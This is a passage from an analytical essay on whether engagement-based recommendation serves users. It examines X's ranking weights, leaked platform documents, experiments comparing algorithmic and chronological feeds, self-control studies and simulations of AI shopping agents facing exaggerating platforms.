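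Time on a platform also varies in value to advertisers. Ten minutes spent comparing hotels may be worth more to them than an hour of prank videos, so platforms that sell advertising sometimes earn more from useful sessions.

A shop that takes a share of each sale gains little from browsing that doesn't end in a purchase. But it has a different reason to bias its ranking, because competition between sellers reduces the profits it shares in.

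A subscription service earns nothing directly from an extra hour. If the monthly fee is 10, its expected income from a subscriber is:

income = 10 ÷ (1 − monthly renewal rate)

At a renewal rate of 95% this is 200, and at 96% it is 250. One percentage point raises the company's income by a quarter, so managers have a strong reason to care about whatever makes people renew. Renewing is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video, so it is better evidence of considered interest, at least for people who make the choice. Many forget to cancel, and a subscriber who never watches anything pays the same fee and costs less to serve.

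The company also gains only from improvements that change somebody's decision. Suppose the service costs 10 a month. Ben values it at 30 and Asha values it at 9, so only Ben subscribes. A new ranking lowers its value to Ben by 10 and raises its value to Asha by 2. Ben still subscribes, Asha now joins, and the company's income doubles. Ben has lost 10, while Asha has gained 1 after paying the fee.

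Some services sell both adverts and subscriptions. Huang and colleagues found that Pandora listeners who heard more adverts were more likely to pay for the version without them. Such a service has the same reason to keep its free version annoying that Mussa and Rosen's monopolist had to lower the quality of Asha's version.

### What the formulas reward

Some of the best evidence about platforms' objectives comes from leaked documents. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on files copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. They showed that when Facebook redesigned its feed in 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", a like scored 1 point, an emoji reaction (including the angry emoji) 5 and a substantial comment 30. According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero in 2020, and the company's data scientists found that people then saw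 less misinformation and disturbing content but were just as active. A ranking that is worse for users is therefore not necessarily more profitable for the platform.

An internal TikTok document described by the *New York Times* in 2021 gave the company's ultimate goal as adding daily users. To reach it, TikTok optimised for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. Reuters reported that lawyers at a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. He testified that Meta had since changed its approach. Lawyers and journalists pick the most damaging documents, and a goal in an old email may never have been built into a recommendation formula. But these documents make it hard to argue that time spent was merely a by-product.

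X's published weights show a single formula more completely. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reported that in 2023 a reply carried the same weight as 27 reposts. By August 2026 it carried the weight of 5. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists smaller weights in the August code, such as 0.4 for clicking on a post and 0.05 for opening a photo or video. He also lists penalties of 31.2 for blocking an author and 58.8 for muting one.

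Changes in a single weight can mislead. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" tap rose by 29% between August and December, but the December weight Mick gives for a like had risen by 42%. The penalty therefore fell relative to the weight on a like, so its increase doesn't by itself show more respect for what users say.

| | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
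| Weight on a like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Likes needed to offset one "not interested" | 86.4 | 78.7 |

The penalty shrank relative to likes but grew relative to copying a post's link, which had a weight of 20 in both months.

X also gives up some predicted engagement on purpose. Antipov describes a final step that rearranges posts so neighbouring ones are less alike, and a boost that can lift new posts by authors with few followers to about fifteenth place. According to Mick, X added labels in November for posts that fish for replies but left them switched off, and in December it began checking them when it builds a feed. Under the new rule, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count, but the switch for that rule isn't in the public files, so the rule may not be active.

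These exceptions rule out the simplest version of the second premise, in which a platform sorts posts by predicted engagement alone. But variety, new authors and less begging for replies could all keep people coming back next month, so the exceptions don't show that X puts users first. They are consistent with the premise if "revenue" includes future revenue.

Other changes suggest a shift towards maximising time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found no sign that the 2023 formula used predictions of how long people would look at a post. The August 2026 code does predict long viewing. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Elon Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately. The article described the effect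 on feeds as uncertain. These two measures can conflict, because padding a post can increase the time people spend on it, but fewer of them will finish it. As Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) argued in December, longer use improves X's statistics but doesn't necessarily mean that its users are satisfied.

### Why surveys carry little weight

Platforms could put stated preferences into the formula directly. All the predictions Antipov lists from X's code are of user actions, and the closest to a survey answer is the "not interested" tap. Other platforms do use surveys, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which reports a one-day workshop in 2024 with 18 people, including staff from seven major platforms. The participants discussed 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted.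 The paper's conclusions are informed opinion, backed by public evidence where it existed, rather than an audit of what the seven companies did.

The participants found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and some evidence that adding predicted survey responses and measures of quality increases it further. If so, a platform that ignores surveys is earning less than it could. One reason it might ignore them is that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

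Suppose a company's experiments can detect a 0.5% change in session length but only a 5% change in satisfaction. A new ranking lengthens sessions by 1% and lowers satisfaction by 2%. The engineers see a clear gain and no clear loss, so they keep it. After ten such changes, sessions are about 10% longer and satisfaction is about 18% lower, even though everyone involved cared about both, followed the evidence and never chose profit over users.

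### Controls that users can set

A cheaper way to learn stated preferences is to let users edit what the platform has inferred about them. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an editable list of topics based on their activity. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram first tested it on short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Hutchinson calls the extension significant and a likely public relations success.

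With such a tool, Maria could ask for more cooking and less celebrity gossip, but not for a feed that was easy to close at eleven. If Instagram then showed her the cooking videos that were hardest to stop watching, it would have followed her instructions but might still leave her worse off.

*Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) tested whether YouTube's user controls change the feed. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. For some volunteers, the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, while for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

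| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The controls had only a weak effect, and the one that most plainly stated what a user wanted had the least. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for complaining about recommendations, so they may not be typical, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Instagram's topic list could work better because it covers whole subjects rather than single videos. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of identical test accounts different topic lists.

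The 2024 workshop found that few people use such controls, although the choices of those who did agreed well with survey answers. Some recent tools are for people who post rather than people who read. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X now lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts, and that it has invited outsiders to suggest changes to its code.

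Time limits are closer to users' considered interests, but a company can offer one without wanting it to work. In 2024 NPR reported on internal TikTok documents that the state of Kentucky had failed to redact properly in a lawsuit. In TikTok's tests, a 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and the company measured the tool's success partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok said the report had quoted selectively. Even so, a prompt that lowers average use by a minute and a half does very little for a teenager who wanted to stop after an hour.

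### Leaving alone and leaving together

The third premise is that dissatisfied users can't easily leave. People who switch apps may lose their followers, their old messages and recommendations tailored to their tastes. The biggest loss is often contact with other people, because a social app is more useful when more of one's friends use it. Economists call this a network effect.

Network effects can keep people on an app that they would all prefer not to exist. Suppose that each of ten friends is worse off by 1 than if nobody used the app, but that anyone who left alone would be worse off by 5, because they would miss whatever the others arranged. All ten stay, and the platform could worsen its ranking until each friend had lost almost 4 more before anyone left.

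Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using real payments to more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

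The usual way to value a free product is to ask how much people would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, both apps made students better off. The second set of answers implies the reverse, so heavy use of a social app is poor evidence that it benefits its users. The students were young and agreed to give up the apps for only four weeks, and other people might value them differently. The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking, because an app with excellent ranking could still be a trap if its main harm was making people who weren't on it feel left out.

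Moving half an hour from one app to another is much easier than leaving a platform altogether. Many people have several video apps on the same phone and lose nothing by opening a different one. Platforms therefore compete hard for users' time even where they barely compete for members. This competition may make rankings worse, because if people open apps on impulse, the app with the most compulsive content gets the most of their time. Competition helps users only as far as their choices between apps reflect their considered interests.

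*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) studies competition in a toy simulation. People in a network can either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and those stuck with a cheat ask a recommender for someone new. Engagement is the number of contacts that people replace, so a recommender can raise it by suggesting more cheats, much as a dating app could gain from bad dates. Recommenders that maximised engagement generally did worse for the society than ones trained to spread cooperation, though not always. Competition between recommenders generally left people better off than having only an engagement maximiser or no recommender. But people in the simulation know at once whether a contact has cheated them, and competition can do much less to discipline recommenders when users can't tell what they are getting.

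### Platforms competing through users' AI agents

An AI agent working for the user could make comparison much easier. The user would say what they wanted, and the agent would query many platforms and rank the results. Two simulations from 2026, by overlapping teams at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, test whether users would benefit.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated a market of six platforms using Amazon data on musical instruments, video games and sports equipment. They had a language model write 1,200 shopping requests per category, each fitting a product that a real shopper had rated highly. Language models also played the platforms, the shopping agent and the shopper. For each request, every platform offered one product with a sales pitch, the agent shortlisted three, and the shopper bought one or none.

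When the agent queried all six platforms, the target product was among the offers nearly nine times in ten, versus about one in five when the shopper entered one platform at random. Shoppers bought it more than four times as often. Much of this follows from the set-up, since by the paper's own formulas the settings alone would put the target among the offers 87% of the time with an agent and 20% without. Real shoppers also don't choose shops at random, and someone who wants a guitar pedal will probably start at a music shop.

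The results about sales pitches are more informative. Two platforms stressed evidence and drawbacks, two gave a balanced account, and two exaggerated with confident, one-sided language but didn't invent facts. The exaggerating platforms made a third of the offers and won 73–78% of the top places. When Hong and colleagues let each agent keep a record of whether a platform's earlier claims had matched the shopper's experience, the exaggerators' share of top places fell to 36–41%, and purchases of the target product rose by about 6 percentage points. The records measured honesty rather than satisfaction. For example, one platform recommended a speaker, warned that it was designed for bass, and still got a high mark for reliability after the buyer returned it for lacking the right sound.

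Without records, exaggerators won between 46% and 78% of top places in the sports category, depending on which of four language models did the ranking. Records lowered the share with all four models.

Increasing competition from 6 platforms to 24 made the target product 8 percentage points more likely to be offered but 13 points less likely to be bought, because it had more rivals for the same three places. Exaggeration mattered even more when every platform stocked the same products. If platforms with different styles offered the agent's top choice, the exaggerated pitch won 97.5% of the time.

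Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, asked whether users end up better off than if they had stayed with their original platform. Each item has a true value between 0 and 1, which a platform can overstate. Suppose a platform claims 0.8 for an item worth 0.6. After the user consumes the item, the agent learns its true value and moves its estimate of the platform's overstatement a fifth of the way towards 0.2. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 0.04 after one item and about 0.18 after ten with the same gap. The agent subtracts this estimate from the platform's later claims, so it can correct for exaggeration as long as the exaggeration is consistent.

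Without these corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum. The agent then learns nothing from the claims and might as well choose at random.

The simulations had 128 users, each making 4,096 choices, and up to 32 platforms. The results below are for 16 platforms and give the average change in value compared with staying on the original platform.

| Market and platforms' behaviour | Claims unchecked | Claims checked |
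|---|---|---|
| Artificial, platforms learn what pays | −0.039 | +0.048 |
| Artificial, platforms always claim the maximum | −0.062 | +0.030 |
| Amazon products, platforms learn what pays | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Amazon products, platforms always claim the maximum | −0.016 | −0.009 |

Checking claims helped in every case. In the artificial market with learning platforms, it turned an average loss into a gain, although about a third of users still did worse than on their original platform. In the Amazon market, about two-thirds of users were worse off than on their original platform, but the average loss was too small to distinguish from zero when platforms learned.

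Users in the Amazon market would have lost slightly even if every platform had been honest, so exaggeration was not the main problem. The best of the 16 offers was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, and random errors in the agent's choices reduced the value users got by 0.046. A product's "value" was also just the similarity between its description and the shopper's profile. When Zheng and colleagues instead used a model trained on shoppers' ratings, users gained on average. The Amazon result is therefore better evidence about when access to more platforms is worth having than about whether real shoppers would benefit.

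Learning which platforms to trust is slow because each purchase tests only one. Suppose the original platform offers items worth 0.5, one rival offers items worth 1, the other 30 offer items worth nothing, and all of them claim 1. Zheng and colleagues prove that, even if the agent corrects fully after a single purchase, the user's first 16 choices will be worth less than 0.1 each on average, compared with 0.5 from staying with the original platform. In the artificial market, users were still behind after 64 choices. At one choice a day, all 4,096 choices would take about 11 years.

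Agents could learn faster by sharing their records. In Hong and colleagues' market, exaggerators won 57% of top places over the first 50 rounds when each shopper's agent kept its own records, and 39% when all the agents pooled them. The advantage had mostly disappeared after 100 rounds, and pooling didn't increase purchases of the target product. Pooling would also give platforms a reason to plant false reports in the shared record, which neither simulation allowed them to do.

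## Evidence from social media feeds

A shopping agent can correct a platform's exaggerations only if it later learns how good the purchase was. Researchers who study social media feeds face a similar problem, because engagement, the easiest thing to record, rises whether a ranking serves people or merely holds their attention.

### Observations that tell the two apart

Suppose someone thinks a ranking is equally likely to serve its users or only to hold their attention, and a study then finds that it makes people spend longer in the app. If 90% of rankings that serve users and 95% of those that only hold attention would have this effect, the chance that this one only holds attention rises from 50% to 51%.

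Suppose the study had instead found that users rated the posts the ranking chose no higher than posts from a chronological feed. If this would happen with 20% of rankings that serve users and 60% of rankings that hold their attention instead, the finding would raise the chance that the ranking is the second kind from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented for illustration. An observation is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Several kinds of evidence distinguish the two hypotheses better than engagement does, though each misses something.

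| Observation | Why it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users engage more with posts they say they don't want | If engagement tracked what users want, the two would rise together | The time the posts cost, and answers people give to seem respectable |
| Users regret a session afterwards | People who wanted the whole session have little to regret | Guilt about harmless fun, and better posts that users never saw |
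| Users set limits on their own use, or pay for them | People who want all of their use gain nothing from a limit | Users unaware of their habit, and whether the ranking caused it |
| Wellbeing changes when the ranking changes | It can fall while engagement rises | Effects that are small or slow |

None of these observations compares a feed with the best feasible ranking, and they describe a ranking at only one date. Results from 2023 describe a system that X has since replaced. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists changes that Elon Musk has announced since X first published its code in 2023, including updates every 24 to 48 hours and a switch to a "lightweight version of Grok", a language model.

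### Ten tweets from each feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person, and covered the page before the person could read them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

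Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this may be because people chose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing against the chronological feed controls for that choice. The comparison can't rule out that users want the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them, so the question about preferences matters.

The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

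| Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
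| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Users could answer the preference question with yes (1), indifferent (0) or no (−1). If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, roughly that of an even three-way split, the overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations would be like moving 5 tweets in 100 from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political tweets would be like moving 14 in 100 from "yes" to "indifferent".

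Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users hardly liked its choices more than the chronological feed's, and they liked its political choices less. At least for politics, these results are more consistent with a ranking that holds attention than with one that serves its users. The ranking presumably did better than the chronological feed on other subjects, since users liked its choices slightly more on average.

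The ratings leave out the value of the extra time people spent, so even the small overall gain may be an overestimate. But they could also understate the benefit, because someone who doesn't want tweets about a bad new law may still be better off for having heard of it. The participants were also younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated only the top of each feed.

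Conflict between impulse and reflection may explain only part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would favour, but some of their choices reflected what they thought other people should see. They also judged feeds as a whole, for example by whether the perspectives were balanced, and ratings of single tweets can't capture that.

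### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and partisan hostility, and more happiness, than the engagement-ranked feed.

Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Daniel, who asked for partisan content, would have had a calmer feed mainly because fewer people in it disagreed with him. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking.

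A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. Hostile content then fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. The feed was no worse by users' own ratings, because the change only swapped tweets they had rated equally.

The simulation drew on few tweets, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare for the new ranking to find. Nobody used the simulated feed, so it provides no evidence about how people would have used it.

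*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an experiment on real X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the screen. A language model scored the political posts for signs of hostility, such as support for violence or attacks on opponents, and the extension then moved hostile posts down for some participants and up for others.

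According to The Decoder, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, while those with more hostile feeds felt more anger and sadness. Milli and colleagues say the same experiment found no fall in likes and shares, so the effect on time is safer to rely on. If a platform had chosen between the feeds by time spent alone, it would have picked the one that made people angrier.

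*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* comes closest to measuring regret. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with those based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

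In this experiment, users clicked less on recommendations based on their ideals and even enjoyed them less, but were more willing to pay for them. If the result holds for feeds, a platform that charged its users would have a commercial reason to serve their ideals. But people who say they plan to use a service again may not do so, and it is easier to approve of serious reading in a survey than to do it every evening.

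In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked feeds by values that users chose with sliders and compared the order with the engagement ranking. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, so the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers conclude that current rankings fundamentally fail to reflect users' desired values.

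That conclusion is too strong. A lack of correlation with the engagement ranking isn't evidence against that ranking, because a feed sorted by posters' surnames would probably also be uncorrelated with it. The sliders also don't measure whether a post is funny or new. To show that the value-based feed is better for users, researchers would need to have people use both feeds for a while and compare the results.

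### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

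| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

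The engagement and wellbeing results, taken together, are the most useful for judging whether the feed served its users. People used X more but reported no improvement in their lives, which is slight evidence against the idea that the extra use was good for them. However, the wellbeing estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published p-value, it is compatible with effects ranging from a gain of 0.04 standard deviations to a loss of 0.10.

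A loss of 0.10 standard deviations would be substantial for this field. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. The experiment on X could therefore have missed an effect as large as that of deactivating Facebook for four weeks.

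### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues trace the lopsided result to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

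Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows accounts it introduced, and switching it off doesn't remove them. Suppose a user follows 50 friends who each post once a day, then follows 10 activists the algorithm recommends, who each post five times a day. Half of the user's chronological feed now comes from those activists. Comparing the chronological feed with the algorithmic one would understate how much the algorithm has changed what this person sees.

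People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been different to begin with. They were older and more educated on average, and the asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But they may also have reacted differently to the same posts, for example because they had a stronger desire for control. The data on feed content come from the few hundred people who installed a browser extension, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

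This makes the experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election look less reassuring. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. According to a summary in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), another of the experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, and attitudes again did not measurably change.

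Both experiments started with people who had already been using the algorithm, so they can't show what happened when those users first encountered it. They correspond to the right-hand column of the table above, where X's algorithm also seemed to have no political effect. Facebook and Instagram may differ from X, and nobody has run the experiment of switching the algorithm on for users of either platform.

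Both hypotheses predict the fall in time spent. The chronological feed was not better in every respect. Guess and colleagues found that it contained more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although less uncivil content on Facebook.

### Does a change of opinion harm the user?

A feed can change someone's opinions without serving them badly. People often change their minds for good reasons, and an algorithm that showed users strong arguments that were new to them would also shift their views. Someone who considers the shift on X harmful because it was towards conservative positions could ask whether an equal shift towards liberal ones would also have been harmful.

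By the test suggested for Daniel, the feed has worked against a user's interests if an invented story changed their mind about the war in Ukraine and they would change it back on learning the story was invented. Gauthier and colleagues measured users' opinions but not whether they were better informed. The drop in posts by news organisations is a reason for concern, though a news post is not always more accurate than an activist's.

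The shift does weaken the defence that engagement ranking merely gives people what they already wanted. Seven weeks were enough to change some of the participants' views and some of the accounts they chose to follow. Their engagement after that point is partly a product of the ranking, as with Maria's taste for gossip. Researchers could ask people at the start of an experiment like this one whether they would accept such changes.

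### Setting limits on oneself

People's behaviour can also show that they want to consume less than they do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. One group received an app that let them set daily time limits for their other apps. Over twelve weeks, that group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers combined.

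Nobody paid this group to cut down, and people who wanted every minute of their use would have had no reason to set limits that stopped them. The result is therefore hard to explain without some problem of self-control. Their use also fell by far more than the minute and a half a day that TikTok's prompt cut from teenagers' use, perhaps because this group chose their own limits.

The researchers paid another group to use the services less for three weeks. Its members cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and still used the services 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, which suggests that their use had partly been a habit. The researchers' model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on social media.

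The same estimate implies that self-control problems do not explain the other 69% of use, so it doesn't support the view that people are on these apps mostly against their will. It also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the experiment limited time on whole apps, and people can also spend longer than they intended on a chronological feed or messages from friends.

A more informative experiment would combine the two approaches by randomly assigning people to an engagement ranking or a chronological feed and offering everyone the same tool for setting limits. If people on the engagement ranking set limits that cut more of their use than those on the chronological feed did, they probably didn't want the extra time the ranking produced. If their limits cut no more than the others' did, it would be reasonable to think they valued most of that time.

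### Values and replies on X in 2024

By 2024, X had changed its ranking several times. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses feeds collected from 715 American users in September and October of that year. Participants rated how much 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, mattered to them. A language model identified the values each post expressed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed.

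They then compared each person's ranking of values with three other rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 would mean exactly reversed ones.

| Compared with the user's own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts by accounts the user follows | +0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promotes, all users | −0.15 |
| Values the algorithm promotes, Democrats | −0.23 |
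| Values the algorithm promotes, Republicans | −0.04 |

People were fairly good at choosing accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm then tended to pick the posts that fitted those values less well. Users underestimated this mismatch. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought the values the algorithm promoted slightly matched their own. In a second study, the mismatch appeared again for Democrats, but the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values.

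The likely cause is that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. The values in posts that people liked or reposted usually matched their own, but for posts they replied to, the match was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but the 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the weighted total if all other engagement had been likes.

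Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, and the algorithm then predicts more replies to posts of that kind and shows more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the study's finding when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with, because people tended to like and repost content that matched their values.

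The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers could analyse 961 engagements by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies. The study didn't change anyone's feed, and Epstein called it observational in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). More basically, the values in a post are not the same as its worth to the reader. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want to see a post about a burglary on their street, even though that post would count as promoting security.

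Showing people only posts that express their values could also produce an echo chamber, as Epstein acknowledged. Arguing with someone who disagrees may be among the more useful things a person does on X, or it may leave them upset. Neither a count of replies nor a list of the person's values can distinguish a useful argument from an upsetting one.

### What changed on X in 2026

A later audit suggests that algorithmic ranking still amplified hostile content, at least for some users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (June 2026) found that X's algorithmic feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed for left-leaning users, with no significant difference for right-leaning users. The audit used automated accounts, so it can't show whether real users wanted that content.

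X then changed the ranking again. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in August that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. According to Bier, whose comments 404 Media added to its story, angry replies had been the main reason people saw ragebait. He said X therefore multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends in July, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. X has not published data that would let outsiders check this.

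EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026) reports that average time on X rose by nearly 40% between the start of the year and late November, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's analysis of data from the research company SensorTower. In the same analysis, time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok was roughly steady in the United States, and time on Reddit fell by about 10%.

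The rise became clear around July, according to Spider's Web, which discussed these figures alongside the studies by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues. That was also the month in which Bier said X had reduced ragebait. If reducing ragebait caused the rise, X gained engagement by showing people less of what they disliked, but a more compulsive feed would produce the same rise.

Andreessen Horowitz found no single explanation for the increase in usage. It considered elections, geopolitical events and the football World Cup, but none fully matched the timing, and it did not rule out a fault in the data. The number of active users was fairly stable until November, when daily users rose by about 8%, so most of the increase came from existing users staying longer. Return visits would have been somewhat better evidence than longer stays that people valued the feed.

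Repeating the 2023 survey would help settle whether the extra time benefits users. It would look much more like a benefit if they now rated the algorithm's political posts above those in the chronological feed.

### Instagram's warning about chronological feeds

Platforms have data that outside researchers can't see, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says the internal evidence favours ranking. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports what he told Australian journalists in September, while the government was consulting on its online safety law. Mosseri said that on a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. He also said that posts by companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed, and users miss more of what they want to see.

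Constantin replies that the Australian law is meant to reduce time on the platform, so the fall in engagement is no argument against it. That is a fair answer to the claim about engagement, but not to the claim about satisfaction. A sharp fall in satisfaction would count in favour of Instagram's ranking, because it distinguishes a ranking that serves people from one that only keeps them on the platform.

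It also conflicts with the results from Twitter, where people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones. Both could be true, since Twitter's users in 2023 may have chosen whom to follow more carefully, while many people on Instagram follow shops and celebrities and rely on the ranking to hide most of those accounts' posts.

The weight Mosseri's claim deserves depends on details that Instagram would have to publish. The satisfaction scores are strong evidence if they come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to feeds, but if they come from people who chose the chronological feed, those people may already have been unhappy with Instagram. The wording of the question also matters, because someone can be less satisfied with a feed and still be glad to have spent the evening doing something else.

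The length of the test could also change the answer. A user who switches to a chronological feed sees every post by a clothing shop they followed years ago for a discount, but after a month they may have unfollowed it. Constantin adds that professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and they will not stop when one user switches it off. A short experiment would therefore make the chronological feed look worse than it might be if many people used it for a year.

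### What people say they prefer

When YouGov asked Americans in general terms which type of feed they prefer, 46% chose chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 2026). Among the heaviest users of social media, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more because the feeds serve them well. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users may instead adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it, which would resemble Maria's acquired taste for gossip. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded each person's use and preference only once.

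Age also matters, since younger people tend to like algorithmic feeds more. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds and 30% chronological ones, compared with 16% and 57% of older adults. If preferences depended only on age and two-fifths of the heaviest users were under 30, then 30% of the heaviest users would prefer algorithmic feeds and 46% chronological ones. Age would therefore explain part of the difference, but it would explain the reversal only if more than about two-thirds of the heaviest users were under 30.

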